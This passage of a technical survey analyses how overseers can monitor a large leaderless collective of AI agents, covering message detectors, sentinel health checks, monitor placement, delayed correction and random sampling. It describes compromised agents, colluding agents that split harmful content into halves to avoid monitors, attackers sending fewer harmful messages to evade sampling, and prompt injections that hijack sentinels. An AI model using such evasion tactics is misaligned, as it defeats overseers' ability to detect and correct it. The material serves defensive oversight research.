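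*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent its own detector and lets it decide which other agents to exclude. Agents debate a question over several rounds, and each one scores the others' contributions with a small trained model, ranks its neighbours and ignores the lowest-ranked. In tests on standard question sets, this method identified close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. The groups recovered about 80% of their lost accuracy after one round of exclusions and about 95% after two.

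This defence is decentralised, but it assumes that the detectors can read the debate transcript, and agents in the example collective see only their own links. Ranking also leads to muting mostly honest agents when attackers are rare. If each of the 1,000 agents muted its lowest-ranked peer, at most 10 of those decisions could mute the single compromised agent of failure A, and at least 990 would mute honest agents.

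*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for groups in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another. The agents have separate owners, and none of them sees the whole task. A cryptographic protocol records every action so that the agents cannot later deny it. An auditor checks this record for breaches of the protocol, and a language model looks for harmful actions that the protocol allows. The auditor detected 98% of attacks and correctly identified the attacker, and recording added negligible delay. Because the audit takes place after the actions, overseers can use it to find and exclude an attacker but not to stop the first attack. Laws and colleagues also assume that malicious agents do not collude, so their results do not cover failure C.

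### How much the prototype detected

Gosmar and Dahl tested their prototype on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. A language model from a different family than the detectors wrote the messages. Two people labelled a sample of 100, and their labels closely matched the intended ones. The harmless half was deliberately hard, with authorised data exports, discussions of security flaws, and messages that quoted attacks.

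Gemma 4 caught 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 0.838, and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 0.114. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are real, was 0.86. The rules alone scored 0.38. They caught 130 attacks, all of them easy, and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages that contained phrases the rules match. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the medium and hard attacks were largely the ones written without those phrases.

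When either the rules or Gemma 4 could raise an alert, the combination caught no more attacks than Gemma 4 alone and produced 27 more false alarms. It worked better to let only the two most precise rules act alone and leave all other messages to the model. This arrangement matched the model's accuracy and settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without calling it.

Qwen3 looked much worse at first, with a recall of 0.434, mostly because it scored many attacks just below the thresholds. When Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half, Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and its false-positive rate from 0.016 to only 0.041. Overseers who compare models at the same fixed threshold may therefore reject a good detector because the threshold doesn't suit it.

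Nearly all of these messages stood alone. In a separate test with 100 longer conversations, the behavioural check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones and 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every harmless one in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question. It missed all ten conversations in which the attack moved from one sender to another, though the rules caught those. Gosmar and Dahl did not test collusion, though they present detecting coordinated attacks as a main advantage of a sentinel that sees the whole conversation.

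### Eleven thousand false alarms a day

Half of the messages in the test were attacks, compared with one in 1,000 in failure A. With Gemma 4's error rates, the detector would raise about 84 true alerts and 11,400 false ones (0.114 × 99,900) a day in failure A, so only 0.7% of the alerts would be true. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the detector.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
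|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.260 | 0.100 | 26 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.838 | 0.114 | 84 | 11,400 | 0.7% |
| Gemma 4 or any rule | 0.838 | 0.168 | 84 | 16,800 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3, original thresholds | 0.434 | 0.022 | 43 | 2,200 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3, new thresholds | 0.689 | 0.041 | 69 | 4,100 | 1.7% |

Qwen3's alerts are the most trustworthy, although its F1 was lower than Gemma 4's. The new thresholds, which improved its F1 so much, make its alerts slightly less trustworthy here. When half the messages in a test are attacks, catching more of them raises a detector's score, and false alarms lower it only a little. Overseers should therefore set thresholds for the base rate of attacks they expect.

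Half of the alerts would be real if Gemma 4 raised 84 false alarms among 99,900 harmless messages. That is a false-positive rate of 0.084%, compared with the 11.4% measured in the test. At the lower rate, overseers would receive 168 alerts a day and could read them all. The test was too small to confirm such a low rate, because a detector that raised no false alarms on its 500 harmless messages might still have a true rate of 0.6%. Confirming 0.084% with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 harmless messages without a false alarm. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the difficult messages in the test, so the real rate may be lower than 11.4%, but it would have to be 136 times lower for half of the alerts to be real.

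Counting alerts by sender helps far more than reading them one by one. An honest agent would draw about 11 false alerts a day, and the compromised agent about 84. If errors fell randomly on messages, no honest agent would come near 84, and the overseers would identify the compromised agent on the first day. But errors won't be quite that random, since an honest agent whose job is to discuss security flaws might draw dozens of alerts. An attacker can also send fewer harmful messages. An agent that sent five a day would draw about 15 alerts, and more than 100 honest agents would reach that number by chance.

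A sentinel has less evidence for detecting the other failures. For failure B, the prototype relied on the model's existing knowledge and flagged 68 of 100 false or unsupported statements and prompts that invited them. It might detect a wrong height for the Eiffel Tower, but it cannot detect that a colleague's file has moved. Failure D contains no harmful message to flag.

To detect failure C, a sentinel has to compare messages. A sidecar sees about 200 a day, which form 19,900 pairs. Together, the 1,000 sidecars see both halves of only about 0.4% of the collective's 5 billion pairs. A sidecar could still catch the agent that receives both halves and puts them together, if it remembers the first half when the second arrives. If the halves meet in a shared file, or on a host without a sidecar, no sidecar will compare them.

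### Detectors that read the graph of interactions

Other detectors analyze who communicates with whom as well as what they write. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run of a system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. The sentinel checks whether each node keeps to its role and whether each edge carries something suspicious, such as a hidden instruction. It also compares chains of edges with a library of attack paths, which are sequences of steps that may look harmless individually but do damage together.

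In one case study, an email asked an automated assistant to forward a "routine notice" containing a malicious link. One agent classed the email as low priority, and another forwarded it. Legitimate automatic replies followed the same path through the graph, so the sentinel also had to check the messages' content and destination. When the sentinel finds a suspicious path but nothing wrong with any single step, it refers the case to security staff.

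He and colleagues report two case studies, both of systems with an orchestrator, and give no detection rate. Their sentinel collects every trace in one place, and they assume that nobody has compromised it. They also leave much of the judgement to language models, and acknowledge that these have weaknesses such as hallucination and susceptibility to hostile inputs.

Several other detectors learn the difference between normal and malicious agents from data. G-Safeguard, which *SAIGuard* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains a graph neural network and isolates the agents it classifies as harmful. A graph neural network is a model that describes each node partly through its neighbours. *BlindGuard* (2025) needs no examples of attacks and combines information about each agent, its neighbours and the whole system. *INFA-Guard* (2026) represents the group by a matrix with an entry for every possible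 channel. For the example collective, the matrix has a million entries, 10,000 of them in use.

As designed, these detectors and SentinelAgent all need the graph in one place. In a leaderless collective, every host would have to report its traffic to a collector, which would be a central node. *SAIGuard* also includes a general method called PREM, which looks for agents that differ from their neighbours. In principle, a host and its ten peers could make that comparison among themselves, but it would miss a group of colluding neighbours that resembled one another.

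Timing is a further problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared graph-based detectors on stealthy attacks, which look harmless. The baseline reached an F1 of 0.72 when agents worked in synchronised rounds, but only 0.38 when each agent worked at its own pace, as in most leaderless collectives. Graph-based detectors that learn from complete rounds of messages then receive a different graph, because some messages are late and some agents act several times while others wait.

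Xu and colleagues built a detector, AcMAS, that needs no graph. It reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a response, and measures how far they are from the average of known normal runs. Its F1 score was 0.94 with synchronised rounds and 0.93 without them. After detection, AcMAS pushes the activations back towards normal instead of isolating the agent. Groups completed 97% of their tasks this way, compared with 83% when a defence cut agents off.

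These tests covered groups of 8 to 80 agents with up to 40% under attack, so the warning about base rates applies again. AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, which only the host of an open-weight model or the supplier of a closed one can provide. Where it can run, it suits a leaderless collective well because it judges each agent individually and no host has to know which agents communicate with each other.

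### Dedicated sentinels or mutual checking

Overseers could save the cost of sentinels by telling agents to check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the sepsis and news tasks of Shen and colleagues. A manager agent divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. The coders could not message one another in the basic version, but all the agents shared a workspace.

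In the sepsis task, no treatment program could meet both the safety target and the budget, so the agents had to choose between them. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and close to zero with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for that safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

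Giving the job to one agent worked better. The manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 26 percentage points above the basic team's. The gain rose to 32 points when everyone also received a written safety specification, while a single agent working alone gained 24. On the news task, the lead alone gained 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the lead and specification together gained 8.5.

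The transcripts suggest why. A language model recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often. Adjusting for the three behaviours in a statistical model removed 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because they were not randomly assigned, and they explained little of it on the news task. But the explanation is plausible, since a coder who tests only one module may never see the patients that the whole program misses.

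These findings seem to conflict with the success of mutual checking in *SentinelNet*, but the settings differ. Feng and Pan's agents could all read the full debate, and the questions had correct answers. In the sepsis task, the harm appeared only when somebody assembled the parts and ran them. Mutual checking can work when every checker can see the evidence, but otherwise somebody needs to be assigned to look for it.

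That is a reason to use dedicated sentinels, but ones that do more than read messages. The safety lead could run the program and repair it, while a sentinel that read only the coders' messages might have found nothing wrong with them. A leaderless collective has no manager to appoint a safety lead, so the overseers would have to appoint one for each shared product and give it access to all of the product's parts. One agent could do this job for a team of nine with a common workspace, but nobody has shown that one could do it for 1,000 agents on separate machines.

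### Who watches the sentinels

When a sentinel raises no alerts, overseers can't tell from its silence whether it has crashed or found nothing wrong. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format in which agents, including sentinels, report their condition. Each agent declares how often it will send a short "heartbeat" signal, and a status server marks it as unreachable if nothing arrives for 2.5 of those intervals. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, overseers would learn of a crashed sentinel within 25 seconds. A coordinator should then restrict the agents that the sentinel was watching until it returns.

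An agent can also keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped, so the protocol lets it report a counter that rises with each completed step. If the counter stays the same for too long while the agent has work in progress, the server marks the agent as stalled. Other components may also report on the agent, and the server displays their observations beside the agent's own. A monitored agent cannot lift a quarantine imposed by a sentinel; only a component with at least the sentinel's authority can.

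That rule stops a compromised agent from lifting its own restrictions, but it would also let a compromised sentinel restrict honest agents until an overseer, or another sentinel with the right credentials, intervened. The protocol limits this harm by recording which credential imposed each restriction, so that people can trace and reverse a series of bad ones.

If 1,000 sidecars each sent a heartbeat every 10 seconds, they would send 8.6 million a day. If one heartbeat in 1,000 failed to arrive, and the losses were independent, two in a row would go missing about nine times a day, each time wrongly marking a sentinel as unreachable. The overseers could investigate nine cases a day, but an automatic restriction would interrupt an honest agent each time, perhaps for only a few seconds.

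The status server is another central node. Gosmar and colleagues allow other arrangements, such as sending reports inside the agents' own conversations, but warn that liveness and governance weaken as the functions spread out, because "no single component has an authoritative view". For such arrangements, they recommend signing each report so that every recipient can check who made it. In the example collective, a sentinel could send its heartbeats to the hosts of its agent's ten peers. Those hosts might disagree about whether it was alive, and the draft protocol does not specify how many must agree for their view to count.

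Heartbeats also don't measure how well a sentinel judges messages. A sentinel that approved every message would still send perfect heartbeats and make steady progress. Overseers could test for this by planting harmful messages in a form that no agent would act on. If its errors were independent, a sentinel with Gemma 4's recall would miss three planted messages in a row less than once in 200 times.

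Planted messages work only for attacks that the overseers have thought of. A sentinel may also share the blind spots of the agents it watches. If both run on the same model, the sentinel may accept the same false arguments as the agent, and a prompt injection that takes over the agent may also take over any sentinel that reads it. A second copy of the model will not help with problems the model cannot recognise, but it can catch problems that the agent did not look for. This is presumably why the safety leads in *Aligning AI Teams* helped even though they ran on the same model as the coders.

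Using a different model or kind of check should reduce the overlap in errors but not remove it. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the rules and Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 23 of the same harmless messages. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about six. The test deliberately included tricky phrases, which may explain much of the difference.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to compare each handoff between agents with a written contract. If the contract allows a 10% discount and the pricing agent grants 40%, the check stops the work before another agent can issue the invoice. Agents cannot persuade such a check to let work through, but it detects only what somebody has written down, and the rules may be wrong. In tests on six simulated workflows, the system halted work 94 times, and 35 of the halts were false alarms caused by faults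 in the checker. When those halts were counted as failed work, four of the six workflows scored worse with the checker than without it. Elina discovered this only after publishing better results, because some of the original scoring programs had counted every early halt as a success.

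## Placing a limited number of monitors and correctors

Overseers will rarely be able to put a sentinel or other monitor on every host, so they have to choose which hosts to monitor. This is a graph problem in which agents are nodes and message links are edges. A monitor on a host can observe every message that crosses that host's edges.

### Seeing every message

To see all the traffic, overseers need a monitor on at least one end of every link between agents. Mathematicians call the set of monitored agents a vertex cover, and its smallest possible size depends on the shape of the network. In a star, where every agent talks only to the one in the middle, a single monitor on the middle agent is enough. In a ring with an even number of agents, every second agent needs one. If every agent talks to every other, all but one need monitors, because any two agents without monitors would share an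 unwatched link.

In the example collective, each of the 1,000 hosts touches 10 of the 5,000 links, so covering every link takes at least 500 hosts. Exactly 500 is enough only if the agents split into two equal halves and every agent's peers are all in the other half. If the links are random, covering them almost certainly takes at least 700 hosts.

If a random 10% of hosts have monitors, a message goes unseen only when neither the sending nor the receiving host has one, so the monitors cover 1 − 0.9² = 19% of messages. Choosing the hosts carefully would hardly improve on this, because the 100 monitored hosts touch at most 1,000 links, or 20% of the total. If a random half of all owners agreed to run monitors, overseers would see 75% of the traffic. To see 95%, they would need monitors on about 78% of hosts.

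Picking up some messages from every agent takes far fewer monitors than picking up every message. Each monitor picks up messages from its own agent and ten peers, so monitors on 91 hosts could in principle cover all 1,000 agents. That would be enough to detect failure A, because the compromised agent sends each of its peers about ten openly harmful messages a day. Placement matters a lot for this goal, since 100 monitors on random hosts would miss about 31% of agents altogether.

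Finding the smallest such set is hard, but a simple greedy method gets reasonably close. *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) describes it for burst pipes, where it repeatedly adds the sensor that detects the most failures not yet covered. If no sensor detects more than k failures, the method uses at most about ln k times the minimum number of sensors, and no efficient method can do better in general unless P = NP. If each monitor covers at most 11 agents, the greedy set is at most about three times as large as necessary.

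### Catching a false claim early

For failure B, the false claim that spreads from neighbour to neighbour, overseers care less about how many messages they see than about how soon the claim reaches a monitor. Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007) gave this problem its standard form in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*. As *Social Sensors in Epidemiological Networks via Graph Eigenvectors* (2021) explains, each outbreak carries a penalty that depends on when a sensor detects it and how far it has spread by then. The aim is to reduce the expected penalty as much as possible. In symbols, a set A of monitors has the value

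F(A) = Σ pᵢ × max M(i, s), with the maximum taken over the monitors s in A.

Here pᵢ is the probability that a claim starts at agent i, and M(i, s) is the harm that overseers avoid if the monitor at s detects that claim. The formula takes the maximum because only the earliest useful detection counts.

Suppose seven agents stand in a line, numbered 1 to 7. A claim is equally likely to start at any of them and spreads one link per step in both directions. Overseers halt it as soon as it reaches a monitor. If the claim starts at agent 1 and the monitor is at agent 4, it reaches four of the seven agents before overseers halt it.

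| Monitors at | Agents spared, summed over the seven starting points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 4 and 2 (greedy choice) | 31 | 4.4 |
| 2 and 5 (best pair) | 33 | 4.7 |

The greedy method first picks agent 4, the best single position, and then agent 2, which adds the most. A monitor at agent 2 is worth 20 alone but adds only 5 once agent 4 has one, because the two would catch many of the same claims. F always has this property of diminishing returns, called submodularity. It guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of monitors. In this example the greedy choice achieves 94%, and it misses the best pair because the method can't undo its first pick.

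Diminishing returns also save computing time. A position that added little earlier can't add more later, so the program can skip it. For a city water network with 12,527 nodes, this cut the time for choosing 20 sensor positions from about 30 hours to one.

The guarantee concerns the average over starting points. An attacker who knows where the monitors are can pick the worst starting point. If the attack starts at agent 7 in the example, the greedy pair spares only three agents and the best pair four. Greedy placement can do arbitrarily badly when the aim is to limit the worst case. Some other early-warning goals also lack diminishing returns. *Forecasting the Flu* (2016) gives the example of choosing sensors that fall ill as long as possible before an epidemic peaks, though it predicts that the greedy method will work well there if the network has hubs, nodes with far more links than most.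 *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) points out that an early alarm doesn't necessarily reveal where a claim came from.

The example collective needs few monitors for early warning. With 50 monitors on random hosts, and if peers overlap little, a false claim has a more than 99% chance of reaching a monitor within two steps. An agent that sends 100 messages a day takes about 2.4 hours to write to all ten of its peers, so overseers would have a few hours to act before the third step, which could spread the claim to most of the collective. This assumes that the monitor has the evidence to recognise the claim as false.

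### Correction that comes too late

A monitor with that evidence could do more than raise an alarm. A corrector is a node with access to verified evidence that pushes its neighbours' beliefs back towards it. Looking up evidence takes time, though, and meanwhile the agents go on talking. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks whether late correction can do harm, using a model in which each agent's belief is a single number and e(t) lists how far every agent is from the truth in round t:

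e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηg

- The term ηL e(t) pulls each agent towards its neighbours. L adds up the differences between an agent's error and each neighbour's, and η sets how far the agent moves in one round. Correctors count as neighbours whose error is always zero.
- The term ηκ e(t−δ) is verification. It pushes every ordinary agent towards the truth with strength κ, but in proportion to the error it had δ rounds ago.
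- The term ηg is a constant pull from faulty agents.

The equation splits into separate patterns of error, each of which grows or shrinks independently of the others. The pattern that fades most slowly is roughly an error that the whole network shares, because neighbours who agree don't correct one another. If discussion does almost nothing to reduce it, only verification is left, and the error settles down only if

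ηκ < 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two, 0.445 for three and 0.285 for five. At the limit, the error oscillates forever with a period of 4δ + 2 rounds, where δ is the delay, so a delay of two rounds gives a period of ten.

Suppose a belief starts with an error of 1, and a verifier corrects it with a delay of two rounds and a strength of 0.8. Over the next four rounds, the error goes to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56. It then rises back past zero and reaches 2.15 in the eighth round, more than twice its starting size. When the belief first reaches the truth, corrections for the earlier, larger error are still arriving, and they push it too far. The verifier also notices this overshoot two rounds late, so it pushes back for too long. With a strength of 0.3, the error overshoots only to −0.26 and then settles.

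Even when the model is stable, the faulty agents' pull leaves a permanent error, which stronger correction (a larger κ) reduces. Overseers who want a small permanent error therefore need fast verification, because strong correction is unsafe when verification is slow. If agents also read one another's messages with the same delay, the limit applies to the combined strength of verification and the pull of neighbours, so neither can be as strong as it could be alone.

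### What the experiments establish

The June version of the paper was titled "Delayed verification destabilizes multi-agent LLM belief". The September 2026 revision claims much less, and its experiments with language models provide little evidence that real verification behaves as the equation describes.

In a simulation with ten nodes and a limit on how hard verification could push, swings began within 2% of the predicted strength at each of three delays. The test could not have been much more precise, because it tried strengths in steps of roughly 3%. But the simulation used almost the same equation as the prediction, so the result is not evidence about language models.

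Itkin then had groups of agents estimate numerical answers to eight questions. A program outside the models calculated a delayed correction and told the agents to follow it. In five of six models, the group's error clearly varied more with a delay of five rounds than with none. For Qwen3.6-35B, it varied almost five times as much. Because the program imposed the correction rule, the result shows only that agents can pass on a badly timed instruction. A verifier who reads evidence and replies in words might not cause the same swings.

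The closest test of ordinary fact-checking used 400 new questions. Three agents discussed each question with four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier with evidence replied either at once or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, which left scores missing because a refusal can't be marked true or false. Delay could have made the group's errors more or less variable, depending on how the missing scores are filled in. Earlier experiments on factual questions were smaller, had mislabelled delays, and were also inconclusive. The model gives overseers a reasonable basis for testing slow, forceful correction before relying on it, but not for adopting the numerical limits.

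The paper also uses the greedy method to place correctors, again with a guarantee of 1 − 1/e. This guarantee covers the reduction in coherence, which measures how much beliefs would fluctuate if every agent received a stream of small random nudges and correction had no delay. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the error that constant faults cause, because a change that lowers coherence can raise that error. On one graph with six nodes, replacing one pair of correctors with another lowered coherence from 2.44 to 2.38 but slightly raised the expected squared error, from 1.64 to 1.67.

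Placing correctors on the agents with the most links can work worse than placing them at random. On a graph of three tight groups joined by single links, eight correctors cut coherence from 9.1 to 2.3 when placed greedily, to 2.5 when placed at random and to 2.9 when placed on the agents with the most links.

### Few strong correctors or many cheap ones

Strong models cost more than weak ones, so overseers have to decide which models to buy as well as where to place them. Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, gives every corrector a price and has more expensive correctors pull harder on their nodes. The greedy method then picks the corrector that reduces coherence most per dollar. If the program also tries every starting set of up to three correctors, the guarantee of 1 − 1/e still holds for any budget.

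The choice between a few strong correctors and many medium ones depends on how quality rises with price. When every agent talks to every other and each extra dollar buys less quality than the last, it is best to divide the budget equally among all the agents. The whole budget should go to one corrector only if quality rises very steeply with price.

Itkin measured this with Qwen3 models, which had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one after reading the evidence. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.86. This rose to 0.94 at 1.7 billion parameters but only to about 0.96 at 32 billion, so many small verifiers are a better choice than a few large ones for this kind of fact-checking. Size mattered more for predicting what a computer program will print. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters did no better than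 guessing, so many small verifiers would be useless for that task. Performance rose to 0.72 at 14 billion parameters.

In a leaderless collective, each additional corrector may require another owner's consent as well as the price of the model. This favours using fewer and stronger correctors than the formula suggests.

### Strong agents at the hubs

In a second model, Itkin has agents copy the majority of their neighbours, except for correctors, which always assert the truth, and some agents that always assert a falsehood. If the network is well mixed and opinion starts evenly divided, the truth wins when the correctors have more links in total than the agents asserting the falsehood. One corrector with 50 links therefore counts for as much as five correctors with ten links each.

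Placing correctors at the hubs had a similar advantage in tests with language models. In a group of 25 small agents, six of which always asserted the falsehood, the truth had an even chance of winning with about 1.7 correctors at the hubs, compared with 7 at random positions. Those correctors were always right. When the correctors instead used a larger model to work out the answer from evidence, the numbers rose to 3.8 at the hubs and 10 at random positions.

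In the first of these tests, the agents were voting on a meaningless label, so they could rely only on their neighbours. As the researcher gave each agent more evidence, the advantage of hubs shrank, and with full evidence it vanished. Where evidence can be shared, giving agents direct access to it may therefore be better than finding the best place for a corrector.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the position of stronger agents affects a group's performance, using a task with no falsehood to correct. Each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours, and could talk only to them. The strong agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the rest on one with 1.5 billion. Groups ended with fewer clashes when the strong agents were at the hubs than when they were at the periphery. The difference was 1.5 clashes in groups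 of 8 agents and 10.6 in groups of 50. Even one strong agent at a hub helped a group of 32.

The advantage of placing strong agents at the best-connected nodes depended on the network having hubs. In a small-world network, most links are local, a few are long shortcuts, and no agent has many more links than the others. There, the advantage shrank to 2.2 clashes among 16 agents. Among 32 agents it reversed, with an average of 33.0 clashes when strong agents were at the best-connected nodes and 30.1 when they were at the edges. Liu and colleagues call the reversal only suggestive, because they didn't record the results of individual runs and can't rule out chance. On another benchmark, MARBLE, in which agents complete separate tasks, the advantage changed sign between repetitions.

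A hub also amplifies mistakes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave each agent part of the information needed to answer a question and put a confident but wrong agent at the hub. The groups answered 9% of questions correctly when the other agents read only their most influential peers, compared with 73% when they read widely. A corrector at a hub would spread its own mistakes just as far, so Itkin warns against letting one fallible corrector dominate a network. Several medium correctors at different hubs are safer if their mistakes don't coincide. In the test with reasoning correctors, their mistakes often coincided because all the correctors tended to fail on the same hard questions.

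The example collective has no hubs, because every agent has ten peers. If the 20 agents of failure C all asserted one falsehood, then under the majority model, preventing it from taking hold would require more than 20 correctors wherever they were placed, plus a margin for chance that grows with the square root of the group's size (about 32 for 1,000 agents). Once everybody believes the falsehood, each agent hears it from almost all its peers, and dislodging it takes far more correctors. Itkin puts the threshold at about 28% of all agents in random networks with five links per agent. The same formula gives about 22% for ten links, or about 220 correctors. Stopping the false claim of failure B after it had spread would therefore take several times as many correctors as stopping it in its first few steps.

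### Unknown hubs and changing links

Most of these methods require a map of the network, which nobody may have in a leaderless collective. Without a map, an overseer can look for hubs by picking an agent at random, asking it to name one of its peers, and placing the monitor on that peer. Agents with many links appear on many lists of peers, so this method tends to find them. *Wiggins* (2015) credits Christakis and Fowler with using the idea to detect contagious outbreaks early by watching the friends of randomly chosen people.

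Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are hubs with 200 links each, and the other 990 have five links each. A randomly chosen agent is a hub 1% of the time. If the links are otherwise random, a random peer of that agent is a hub about 29% of the time, because the hubs have 2,000 of the 6,950 link ends. The method works best on networks like this one, with a few very large hubs. It has no advantage over random choice in the example collective. It also relies on agents or their hosts to name their peers honestly.

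A map of the links goes out of date as they change, so careful placement is worthwhile only if links last considerably longer than it takes to map them and move the monitors. Suppose the example collective has the rare structure that lets 500 monitors see every message, and then all its agents switch to random new peers overnight. The next day, the same 500 monitors would see only about 75% of messages, no more than 500 randomly placed monitors would. Monitors on a random 10% of agents would see 19% of messages both before and after the switch.

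Overseers can also activate monitors in response to trouble instead of running them constantly at locations chosen from the network's structure. *Spread of pathogens in the patient transfer network of US hospitals* (2015) compared a fixed set of sensor hospitals with a changing set, in which a hospital became a sensor for some days after admitting an infected patient. The best choice of sensors stopped changing once that period reached five days, and each sensor then had to be active only about half the time. An overseer could similarly install dormant monitors on many hosts and switch one on when a suspicious message reaches its host. A check that uses little compute would have to run all the time to detect that message.

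## Sampling interactions for inspection

Monitors can copy far more messages than people can read. With monitors on 100 randomly chosen hosts in the example collective, overseers would receive about 19,000 messages a day and have time to read 500. If they read only the messages that a sentinel flags, they would miss every kind of harm that the sentinel doesn't recognise. A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like, and overseers can calculate how much it is likely to miss. Suppose every host keeps a log, so that overseers can draw the sample from all 100,000 messages.

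### What a random sample catches

If a share p of all messages is harmful, each randomly chosen message is harmless with probability 1 − p. All n messages in a sample are then harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one harmful message is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For failure A, the single compromised agent, p is 0.001. If overseers read 500 messages a day and recognise every harmful one they read, they have a 39% chance of finding the agent on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If they recognise only half, the chances fall to 22% and 71%. The agent can also hide by misbehaving less. If it sent five harmful messages a day instead of 100, its chance of being found would be only 2.5% a day, and it would go undetected for about 40 days on average.

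If overseers read a share f of all messages and k of the messages are harmful, they find at least one harmful message with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, which again gives 39% for failure A. Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread harm and bad at finding isolated harm. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of an audit that inspects 10% of items. It catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time.

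By the rule of three, if all n messages in a sample are harmless, overseers can be 95% confident that the share of harmful messages is below 3/n, because a sample would contain no harmful messages only about 5% of the time if the share were 3/n. For a day's sample of 500 messages, that limit is 0.6%, which still allows for 600 harmful messages a day, six times as many as failure A produces. Ruling out failure A takes 3,000 harmless messages, or six days of reading, and requires that the share stayed the same throughout. If an attacker took over an agent last night, the previous five days of harmless messages provide little evidence about its current behavior.

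For failure B, the formula gives the chance that overseers read the false claim, but not that they recognise it as false. After the claim has spread two steps, it has appeared in about 100 messages, and there is a 39% chance that overseers have read it. After three steps it has appeared in about 910 messages, and they will probably have read it four or five times. The repetition might prompt somebody to check it.

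Failure D is a change in proportions, which random samples can measure. Suppose 10% of messages are requests for human approval. A week's sample estimates that share to within about one percentage point, so a fall to 9% would be hard to distinguish from chance when comparing one week with the next. Comparing four-week periods would show the fall clearly.

### Messages, conversations and agents

A reader can notice failure C only by seeing both halves of one of the day's 200 linked pairs. If overseers sample messages independently at a rate of 0.5%, the probability that they read both halves of a given pair is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. They would therefore read a complete pair about once every 200 days. Doubling their staff would only shorten this to about once every 50 days.

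Suppose instead that overseers pick whole conversations, meaning all the messages that belong to one piece of work, whichever links they travel over. If each conversation has 20 messages, the collective has 5,000 conversations a day, and overseers can read 25 of them for the same effort. Each pair now has a 0.5% chance of being selected whole. If the 200 pairs are in 200 different conversations, overseers read at least one complete pair on 63% of days.

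| What overseers read each day | Chance of finding failure A | Chance of reading a full pair in failure C |
|---|---|---|
| 500 single messages | 39% | 0.5% |
| 25 whole conversations | 5% if the agent's messages fall in 10 conversations, 39% if they fall in 100 | 63% if each pair has its own conversation |
| Everything that 5 agents send | 0.5% | 0.4% if the halves come from different agents, 10% if from the same one |
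| One message from each of 500 agents | 50% | At most 0.5% |

Reading one message from each of 500 agents is the best plan against failure A. Everything the compromised agent sends is harmful, so if overseers check the other 500 agents the next day, they are certain to find it by the end of the second day. The same plan is useless against failure C, so overseers who fear both have to divide their time.

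The 63% figure also depends on how the colluding agents spread their messages. If they packed ten pairs into each of 20 conversations, overseers would catch them on only about 10% of days, but would then find ten pairs at once.

Studies of internet traffic confirm that the unit of sampling matters. Data travels in packets, and the packets of one connection form a flow, so packets correspond roughly to messages and flows to conversations. For *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Mai, Chuah and colleagues took 17 hours of traffic from a large internet provider's backbone, in which a detector had found 21 sudden surges in the number of new flows, and ran the same detector on samples of it. They sampled packets at random, flows at random, and with two methods that favour large flows. Smart sampling picks flows with a probability that rises with their size, and sample-and-hold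 picks a random packet and then keeps the rest of its flow.

| Method | Surges found at 1 packet in 10 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random whole flows | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Smart sampling | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample-and-hold | 18 | 2 | 1 |

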